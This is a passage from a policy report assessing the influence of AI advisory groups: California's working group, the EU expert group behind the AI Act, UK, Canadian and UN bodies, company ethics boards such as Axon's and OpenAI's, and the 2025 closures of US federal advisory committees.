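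The task force's November 2019 report set out general principles and recommended creating a central office for the subject. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed an algorithms officer by executive order the same day, but the next mayor folded the post into a larger technology office in early 2022. Some members were so dissatisfied that they contributed to a "shadow report" that the AI Now Institute published in December 2019. The city council eventually acted on part of the original idea with a local law that, since 2022, has required agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. This is close to the list the task force had needed at the start.

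#### California

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. California's group began the same day, when he asked three scholars to help the state design better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

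The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and issued its final report in June. The report set out principles that a bill could follow, without saying which bill the state should pass. Under these principles, developers should disclose how they manage safety, the state should collect reports of serious incidents, the law should protect employees who raise concerns, and outside experts should be able to test models. Unlike New York's task force, the group didn't need confidential information from its sponsor, because it drew its evidence from published research and the history of other industries, such as tobacco and energy.

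Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he expanded it to include safety disclosures and incident reports, and said he had drawn on the working group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and normally to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and protects whistleblowers. The July version also required independent audits, but that requirement was removed before the final vote.

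The main ideas in SB 53, including safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, had already appeared in SB 1047, so the report's contribution was probably political. Newsom could sign a law that followed his own experts' advice without seeming to reverse his veto, which fits Tama's view that panels work by making existing proposals safe to support. But he might have signed SB 53 without the report, because it was much milder than SB 1047, lacked the threat of lawsuits for catastrophic harm, and had Anthropic's endorsement. The group met two of Tama's three conditions, an executive sponsor and a narrow mandate, and it reported while a bill was pending. New York State adopted a similar law that December.

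## What have AI advisory groups in other countries and at the United Nations achieved?

California's working group probably gave Governor Newsom backing for ideas that were already in an earlier bill. The influence of advisers in Europe, Canada and the United Nations is also hard to establish. Their advice may have changed a decision, supplied wording for one the sponsor already intended to make, or had no visible effect. Wording can matter a great deal if it ends up in a law.

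### The European Union's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and asked it for ethics guidelines first and policy recommendations second. The Commission was not planning a law. The EU's data protection regulation had only just taken effect, and industry warned that more rules would push Europe further behind, according to *The European Union's AI Act*, a 2025 chapter by Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung. Smuha, a legal scholar, coordinated the expert group for the Commission, so she knows its history but has some stake in its reputation.

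The European Commission's expert group on AI published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements for AI systems, including human oversight and accountability, and turned them into a list of questions for developers, which more than 350 organisations tried out.

#### Did industry soften the limits?

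The group had asked two members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their proposals included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger complained that industry members had then pushed to remove the term from the text, along with the word "non-negotiable". The final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, also blamed industry. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats, and only four members were ethics experts.

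Smuha replied in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group had adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no interest could impose its view on the others. Any member could have filed a written dissent, and none did. She argued that critics who wanted binding rules were wrong to blame the group, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines. The guidelines also kept a general rule that nobody should go ahead with a system in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

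The consensus rule is a weaker defence than it sounds, because it let members block a red line as easily as they could block its removal. A vote would hardly have helped the ethicists either, since industry held half the seats. The general limit also lets developers decide when it applies, which a list of forbidden uses would not.

One cut followed objections from academics rather than industry. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw over a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, and the group reduced it to a footnote. Metzinger signed the guidelines. In a commentary excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", but still the best in the world on the subject.

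#### The decision to legislate

The group's 33 policy recommendations, published in June 2019, went further by calling for a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks and for making the guidelines mandatory in the public sector. They also asked the Commission to consider legal duties for private companies, including checks on some systems before use. They included a ban on AI-based risk-scoring, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), though many other passages only recommended further study.

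A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised legislation on AI. Smuha and Yeung write that "we will never know" whether the recommendations were a catalyst. Smuha's own *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, however, lists the legal gaps that the group had pointed out as one of three reasons why the Commission changed course, alongside pressure from civil society and some companies' wish for legal certainty. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) instead attributes the law to von der Leyen's pledge and to requests from the European Parliament and national leaders. The group probably added to pressure that was already building, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

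The Commission's first plan for the law, a White Paper of February 2020, disappointed many members. The Commission divided AI systems only into high-risk and other systems, and ignored the group's advice on unacceptable risks. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results, that members had learned of the White Paper from the press, and that they had seen no sign of one of the group's more ambitious proposals, for 720 professorships in AI ethics across Europe.

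#### What the law kept

That judgement came too early, because when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it described the duties for high-risk systems as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines". High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or detects exam fraud. The table shows how the final Act, adopted in 2024, treats the guidelines' seven requirements.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Treatment in the 2024 Act |
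|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Makers of high-risk systems must provide for human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Makers of high-risk systems must ensure accuracy, robustness and cyber security |
| Privacy and data governance | Makers must manage data quality; privacy is mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Makers must give buyers information about high-risk systems; users must know when they are talking to a chatbot |
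| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Makers must look for harmful bias in high-risk systems; most of the rest is voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Makers must keep documents and logs, and list many high-risk systems in an EU database |

The group therefore supplied much of the content of the law, which imposes heavy fines on companies that break it. The Commission might have written similar duties without the group, since it noted that many other codes of ethics contained the same principles. But few of the American groups had a sponsor that named their report as the source of binding requirements.

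The Act covers harm to society much less fully than faults in products. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* compared the 2021 proposal with the guidelines and found that protections for human autonomy, explainability, non-discrimination and the environment, among others, were missing. Members of the expert group had founded ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, so they were comparing the proposal with their own work. Legislators later added some of the missing protections. From December 2027, the Act will require public bodies, and firms that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance, to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights, much as the group had suggested. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But all seven requirements appear together only in its introductory text, where *Recital 27* describes them as non-binding.

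The Act also includes some of the expert group's red lines. It bans several kinds of social scoring and, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats, live facial recognition by police in public places. It addresses disguised AI through the duty on chatbots. It does not cover military systems, so it does not include the proposed limit on autonomous weapons. The White Paper did not address unacceptable risks, and the 2021 proposal added them after a public consultation, so campaigners and members of parliament may deserve as much credit for these bans as the expert group.

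The group's advice was less useful on the most capable models. The Act requires developers of these models to test for systemic risks and report serious incidents, but legislators added those rules after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2019 footnote, the group had noted that many of its members considered superintelligence an unrealistic concern.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the part of the law that drew most on the group's guidelines, until December 2027 or later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also weakened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, but it banned AI systems designed to make intimate images of real people without their consent, adding to the list of forbidden uses that industry members had resisted in 2019.

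#### Advice from the ethics committee

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is a standing committee of the European Commission. Its 2018 statement on AI was the first theoretical input to the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, so some of its influence on the AI Act probably came through that group.

On 16 November 2026 it and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The two groups warned against compromising existing legislation and asked for effective enforcement of the AI Act. They were willing to let lower-risk uses move faster, but wanted stronger testing of systems that are highly autonomous or hard to withdraw. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it.

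The advice came four months after legislators finished amending the Act, too late to affect the amendments. Officials might use it in later disputes over enforcement or budgets. The advice is only three weeks old, and nobody can yet trace a decision to it.

### Britain's AI Council

The British government created the AI Council in 2019, after a review of the AI industry recommended one. It was a committee of independent experts with no statutory basis. In January 2021 it published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy and long-term investment in research, skills and data. Two months later the government announced that it would write a strategy, which it published that September.

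The government responded quickly, so the advice plausibly changed its decision. But it had agreed a "sector deal" with the AI industry in 2018, and many other countries already had national strategies, so ministers may have needed little persuading. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later credited the council's advice with a "key role" in the strategy and in the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, but it did so in a notice thanking members as their terms ended, which is unlikely to be a frank assessment. The white paper left the regulation of AI to existing regulators, including the Bank of England and the FCA, whose own forum on AI had reported a year earlier.

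The council was also early to raise the subject of foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt for many tasks. In December 2022 it called for rapid government action on them, according to a later AI Council policy paper. By the following spring the government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million to spend. The success of ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, would have drawn ministers' attention to these models anyway. The council may have helped officials act sooner, but the evidence does not separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

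The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The minutes record that the science secretary wanted to use the members' expertise "in a more flexible manner" (AI Council, 2023). Under the council's terms of reference, members served for up to three years, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The department let the members' terms run out and invited them to join a wider pool of individual advisers. The minister Paul Scully, asked in Parliament why the council had gone, said the pool would "expand the diversity of input" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023).

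Ministers could have kept the council going by appointing new members when the terms expired, but they seem to have preferred the taskforce, which had its own money and staff and could test models. By September the taskforce also had its own advisory board. That month, the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Neil Lawrence, the board's interim chair and a member of the AI Council, said that "there was no conversation with me" before the decision, according to Computer Weekly (2023).

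The council ended better than many committees, because by then the government was acting on the subject of its last major advice. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, one of the leading public bodies that test AI models. But the council published minutes and papers, whereas outsiders cannot easily find out what individual advisers tell officials in private.

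### Canada's council and its one-month task force

Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, before most other countries. In May 2019 its innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, announced an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later co-chaired. One working group studied how to turn Canadian research into products, another asked the public what it thought about AI, and both published reports.

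In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced its main proposal for regulating AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Critics objected that the government had not consulted the public properly beforehand, even though its AI advisory council had a working group on public views. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had Parliament suspended, so anything the council contributed to it has no legal effect. The council's reports are hard to connect to any particular decision.

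In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, named a task force of fewer than 30 people and gave it the month of October to advise on a new national strategy. A public consultation that month drew more than 11,000 responses. Civil society groups complained that the schedule was too short and that industry had too much influence.

A short deadline need not have made the task force ineffective. Nicholas Brady's panel on the 1987 crash had only 60 days, but its five members answered a narrow question in a single report. Solomon's advisers submitted separate papers on subjects ranging from research and computing to public trust. The government received many ideas but no common position that it would have to accept or reject, and a minister could find support in the papers for many different choices. Before he appointed the task force, Solomon had also already decided to produce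 a strategy, so the members could affect only the strategy's content. The government appointed another council on AI in October 2026.

### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set up a High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 and made seven recommendations. The members argued for a larger UN role partly because 118 countries had taken no part in any of the influential international efforts to govern AI, according to a summary by Fudan University.

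Two of the recommendations were for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Within days, member states endorsed both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that they adopted at a UN summit. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325 in August 2025, less than two years after the group was formed, which is unusually quick for an advisory group.

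The final report had less influence than its timing suggests. Diplomats had been negotiating the Compact for months, and its first draft, from April 2024, already contained a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. The advisory body's interim report, which called for regular assessments of AI, came out in December 2023, early enough to influence that draft. But Canada and France had already proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

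The advisory body therefore probably helped to turn an existing idea into one that most governments could accept. The report mostly supplied Guterres with arguments for the larger UN role he wanted. It may have influenced member states more, because they had not committed to either institution when the body began work.

Governments were quickest to accept proposals that cost little and were not binding. The scientific panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue does not negotiate binding rules. The advisory body had also recommended a global fund to help poorer countries build computing power and skills. In July 2026, Guterres was still promising to "set out proposals" for helping countries build that capacity (United Nations, 2026).

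#### The panel's first report

The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against, as did Paraguay. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, became co-chairs.

The UN's AI science panel had less than five months before its first deadline, whereas the IPCC takes years over a full assessment. On 1 July it published a 59-page preliminary report covering seven fields, including the economy, security and human rights. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), and the panel warned that the time for agreeing common rules might be short. According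 to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026), the panel also concluded that AI would not benefit countries equally unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and cooperation.

Guterres told governments "do not wait" and said nobody could still plead ignorance, according to UN News (2026). The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN invited all 193 member states, which gave countries outside the usual summits a place to discuss the evidence. But that summer's international meetings exposed a widening gap between the US and China, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In Geneva, Bengio said "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting the speed and direction of AI, as quoted in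 ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

The panel's method makes its influence harder to see. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The AI panel publishes in its own name, so it can write more quickly and freely, but no government has endorsed the result. Ressa asked in an interview with UN News whether member states would now act. Five months after the report, there is no clear example of a government changing a decision because of it. The report did inform the discussion in Geneva, which the General Assembly had already arranged. The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in 2027, when the panel will have had a full year to prepare.

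## What have company and industry advisory boards on AI achieved?

Few rules apply to company advisory boards, so a firm that appoints outside advisers on AI controls who they are, what they are asked, which plans they see and how long they serve. But a company can change a product without a new law or a budget vote, so an executive who accepts the advice can act on it at once.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States, has an unusually well-documented AI ethics board. Axon set it up in 2018 to advise on AI products but gave it no power to approve or reject them. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. Each could receive $15,000 a year in fees. Members signed agreements to keep products secret during development, and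 to keep any that Axon dropped secret permanently. Members who talk a company out of a product may therefore never be free to name it, so some of a company board's biggest successes may stay hidden.

Axon promised to involve the board at the earliest stage of new products, when changes cost little. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help staff the board and prepare its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member. But most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of the secrecy agreements. NPR's *Body Camera Maker Weighs Adding Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) reported that a civil rights coalition argued that an ethics process would "have no legitimacy" unless it centred on people in the most heavily policed communities. The board's members admitted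 that it was not as diverse as it should be.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on hard cases under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also sat on the European Union's expert group. Kent Walker, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), promised four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions.

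The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from Google's AI ethics council within a week, saying it was not the "right forum", according to Mobile World Live. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on gay and transgender people, Time reported. The appointment of a drone company's head also revived concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019). On 4 April Google ended the council before its first meeting, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

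Google had tried to include a range of political views on the council, and this contributed to its closure. A federal agency that appointed James could have cited its legal duty to balance points of view. Google could cite only its own judgement, and its critics were staff who had forced it to retreat from a military contract the year before. It could have replaced James or continued with the remaining members, but closing the council was quicker.

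### Axon and its ethics board

#### Face recognition

The Axon board spent much of its first year considering whether police body cameras should identify people by their faces. In June 2019 it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for this use to be ethical. The software was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour, and a false match could lead police to stop the wrong person. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop products that match faces to a database, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

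Axon gave up less with this promise than it might seem. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product at the time. With the board's support, it could continue with software that finds and blurs faces before police release footage. Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as promising only that the company would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time". Still, police forces wanted the feature, and the company publicly turned down a likely source of revenue on its advisers' recommendation.

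The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, promote legislation on licence plate readers and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. People who have given years to a board have reason to overstate its influence, but these members were leaving in protest, which makes their praise more believable.

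#### Taser drones

In May 2022 Axon's advisory board voted 8 to 4 against a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise fire a gun. Members accepted that the drones could save lives, and they had drafted safeguards in case Axon went ahead, including a ban on autonomous firing and a requirement that police get legislators' authorisation to use the drones. But according to the Policing Project, the majority thought that some police agencies failed to enforce their own rules and that releasing the weapon would be irresponsible.

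On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to cameras with live video. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Smith comparing the drones to fire sprinklers. The board had never evaluated this use, and for years it had warned Axon against real-time surveillance. Nine of its 12 members resigned.

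Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone as nine members of its ethics board resigned. The public announcement of the plan had drawn wide criticism, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes Smith's complaint that the members left before the company "had a chance to address their technical questions", and Friedman's reply that a working product was years away and Smith had no reason to bypass the board. Resigning was the strongest action the members could take, but they could take it only once. By September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones.

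#### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on the cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or otherwise high-risk, and 724 more with serious warrants. Officers on the street did not see the matches, which staff reviewed later. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that the test was research, not a product launch.

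The 2019 advice had not ruled out face recognition permanently, so better software could justify reconsidering it. But the board had set other conditions, including equal accuracy across races and a public, democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Friedman wanted the company to publish its evaluations. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had reviewed the trial without objecting, but the provincial privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission.

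Axon now has an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it calls independent (Axon, 2026). Smith wrote that the company was proceeding in Edmonton with "insights" from this council, but did not say whether its members had supported the trial. Outsiders could compare the first board's advice with what Axon did because the board's report was public.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced a council of eight specialists in psychology, psychiatry and related fields in October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. By June 2026 the company's page named six. The council advises on how people of all ages can use ChatGPT and the video app Sora healthily. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company makes the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

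OpenAI says individual members of its council helped shape its parental controls before the council formally existed. They advised on which controls to build first and how to tell parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and the company says their comments made the messages more caring. Their contribution was modest, since OpenAI was already building the controls.

In January 2026, OpenAI briefed the council on an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get past the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

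OpenAI kept working on ChatGPT's adult mode, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, but it postponed the launch. NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* attributes the delay to the council's concerns and to technical problems. At one point the age checks mistook about 12% of minors for adults. An error rate that high could have delayed the launch even if the council had approved, so it is unclear how much difference the advice made.

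The public learned of the vote from a newspaper. OpenAI had promised to share what came out of the council's work, but it did not commit to publishing the advice or responding to it. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up two councils of outside advisers, one on AI's economic effects and another on national security and the public sector. Like OpenAI's council, they can advise the company but not overrule it.

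### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave outsiders power over some of its decisions. Its Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether to restore or remove particular posts, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta may refuse them, but it has promised to reply publicly, normally within 60 days. Meta funds the board through a trust, initially with $130 million, which makes it hard for executives to punish members for a ruling.

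In the best-known case, Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not allow indefinite ones, and it gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set a two-year term and published rules for similar cases. A purely advisory board might have persuaded Facebook to do the same, but the company could have ignored it without breaking a commitment.

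On AI, the board has had more effect through advice than through rulings. In February 2024 it considered a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Meta's rule on manipulated videos covered only AI-made videos showing people saying things they had not said. The board therefore let the post stay up, but called the rule incoherent and recommended labels for altered content. In April Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated material and credited the board's feedback. Meta's duty to reply probably helped, as did the fact that labels were cheaper and less controversial than removing posts.

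Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual cases, but it does not control the company's wider policy. It decides a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board had no power to prevent either change. In April the board criticised Meta for making the changes in haste and asked it to assess their effect on human rights. The board also has no power to stop a new product, so a board with the same powers could not have blocked the products that advisers to Axon and OpenAI objected to.

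### Industry advice to governments

Industry groups sometimes advise their own members, as bankers did on derivatives, and they can also advise governments that have not asked. In October 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the private successor to the US national commission on AI, and the chipmaker NVIDIA created a task force on AI and the future of work. SCSP (2025) said that its chair, Eric Schmidt, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had directed them to do so.

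The sponsors gave the task force some features that had helped official commissions. SCSP (2026) named a senator from each party, Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, as co-chairs alongside an NVIDIA co-founder and SCSP's president. The members included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada. None of the people it named came from a trade union, although the task force's subject was workers' jobs.

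The task force published its final report in December 2026, with 19 recommendations to be designed or implemented, ideally within 12 to 24 months. It found no mass unemployment caused by AI and mixed evidence on entry-level hiring, according to SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*. It therefore proposed that the government collect better data and agree in advance on labour-market thresholds that would trigger extra help for workers. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because politicians can accept the plan without first agreeing on how many jobs AI will destroy.

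Some of the proposals would also benefit the sponsors. Subsidised AI accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses would bring AI companies new users, and more shared computing would increase demand for chips. Others might cost them money. The task force listed revenue from the AI sector as one possible source for a fund to support workers, but did not specify an amount or a mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026).

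The report is only days old, so it has no results to assess yet. No government department has to answer it, and none of its recommendations has confirmed public funding. The suggested window closes in December 2028, just after a presidential election. But the task force wants industry and charities to lead the partnership that would provide the AI accounts, so NVIDIA and OpenAI could help to start it without waiting for Congress. Whether they do will be an early sign of how seriously the industry takes its own advice.

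### Why companies prefer advice

The main argument for keeping boards advisory is that the company remains responsible for its decisions, as OpenAI has said of itself. Directors answer to shareholders and courts for what a company sells, while outside experts who meet a few times a year usually do not. Companies can also argue that they would show less to a board that could block a product. Axon's first board reported in 2019 that the company had never refused it information, but Axon might have been less open with a board that had a veto.

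Another reason, according to the Axon members, is that legislatures and courts were slow to react to new technology, so companies had to govern themselves to some degree. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation of AI can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government's involvement.

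Critics reply that a company can take credit for listening to an advisory board and still ignore it when the stakes are high. Axon announced its school drones in 2022 without consulting its board, although it had promised to. But the critics do not necessarily want stronger company boards. Friedman told the Associated Press that local legislators should debate the use of face recognition, and that the choice should not belong to police agencies alone and "certainly not" to vendors. A veto for Axon's board would have stopped the drone pilot, but it would also have given a public decision to the board's 12 members.

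The companies' case is stronger when the advice concerns their own customers, who can complain or leave if a product serves them badly. It is much weaker for police cameras, because the people being filmed did not buy the cameras and cannot switch to a competitor. They depend on lawmakers to set limits that Axon cannot drop at will.

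## Why do so many advisory groups end without results?

How an advisory group ended is a better guide to whether it failed than how long it lasted. Google closed its council on AI ethics after nine days, before the first meeting. Nicholas Brady's task force on the 1987 crash lasted about nine weeks, but it disbanded because it had delivered the report President Reagan wanted.

### Four ways to end

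Most commissions deliver a report and then dissolve, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The task force on climate disclosure dissolved after regulators had begun to write its advice into law. Because commissions are always going to disband, a finished commission's lack of results comes from what its sponsor did with the report.

Other groups end because their charter or their members' terms run out and nobody renews them. Most US federal committees expire unless they are renewed, so an official can end one by doing nothing, without having to give a reason. The Federal Register's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists the presidential committees that Donald Trump extended until 30 September 2027.

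A sponsor can also end a group before its term or task is over, as the homeland security department did with its AI Safety and Security Board. In June 2025 the health department ended NExTRAC, a biotechnology committee that began in 1974 by writing the recombinant DNA rules. The official database listed cost as the reason, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The head of the NIH, Jay Bhattacharya, told the committee at its last meeting that he was no less committed to seeking advice.

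Finally, a group can exist on paper without meeting, like the National AI Advisory Committee. In 2025 the NIH cancelled thousands of research projects and centralised its reviews of grant applications without convening either of the two committees that normally advise on such changes. When the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), an advocacy group, reviewed the state of federal advice, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests, had not met since March 2025.

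Some committees are idle for reasons other than neglect. Public Citizen lists more than two dozen health committees as "administratively inactive". One was to advise on a long-term care insurance scheme that Congress repealed in 2013. The FDA has recommended closing another, on risk communication, but only Congress can do that.

### The closures of 2025

On 19 February 2025, Trump signed an order that named six committees for closure, including one on long Covid, and gave three White House aides 30 days to propose more. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), required the aides to look for "unnecessary" committees but did not define the word. In June 2019, Trump had told agencies to cut the number of committees by at least a third, as Hou reported in *Trump Issues Executive Order that Could Reduce Scientific Advice*.

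The 2025 order led to far more closures than usual. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* (2025) analysed the government's database and found that about 160 committees, roughly 15% of the total, closed in the fiscal year to 30 September 2025. Since 1997, an average of 39 committees had closed each year, and administrations had usually created more than they closed, about 47 a year. The Trump administration had created six. Almost a third of the closures went against the recommendation of the agency that ran the committee.

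Nearly half of the closures were at the health department. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026), which reprints a Nature analysis, counts 77 there in 2025, compared with two in fiscal 2024. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a different total of 150 closures at science agencies in 2025, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public.

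| Committees closed | Agencies covered | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 160 | Whole federal government | Fiscal year to September 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
| 77 | Health department | 2025 | Scientific American |
| 75 of 273 | Health department | 2025 | Public Citizen |
| More than 100 | Science agencies | 2025 | Scientific American |
| 150 | Science agencies | 2025 | Michigan Public |

The small difference between 75 and 77 may be due to timing, since Public Citizen used the database as it stood in October 2025. The two totals for science agencies are further apart, probably because the Union of Concerned Scientists counts more agencies as scientific. Its total of 150 seems too close to the 160 for the whole government, but it covers calendar 2025, which includes three months outside Bloomberg Law's fiscal year. The Union also found that the number of committees fell from about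 1,000 at the start of 2025 to just over 750 in 2026. That drop is larger than 160, so closures probably continued. The database can't settle the matter, because in 2026 its records of terminated committees still stopped at 2024.

These totals overstate the loss of policy advice in one respect. Of the 75 health committees on Public Citizen's list, 49 were at the NIH, and most of those scored grant applications. The NIH has moved much of that work to temporary panels. According to Bloomberg Law, these panels are exempt from the rules on openness and balance. The energy department replaced six specialist committees with one and asked the new committee to study priorities for AI and quantum science.

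In another respect, the totals are too low, because they leave out committees that survived in name only. The homeland security department left about a dozen without members. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the main vaccine committee and chose their replacements. The FDA's committees met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 the year before, while the agency began to hold "expert panels" outside FACA. At one panel, on hormone therapy for menopause, the public could not testify and the FDA recorded no conflict-of-interest statements from members. The agency later removed most of the warnings from oestrogen products.

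### Were the closed committees useless?

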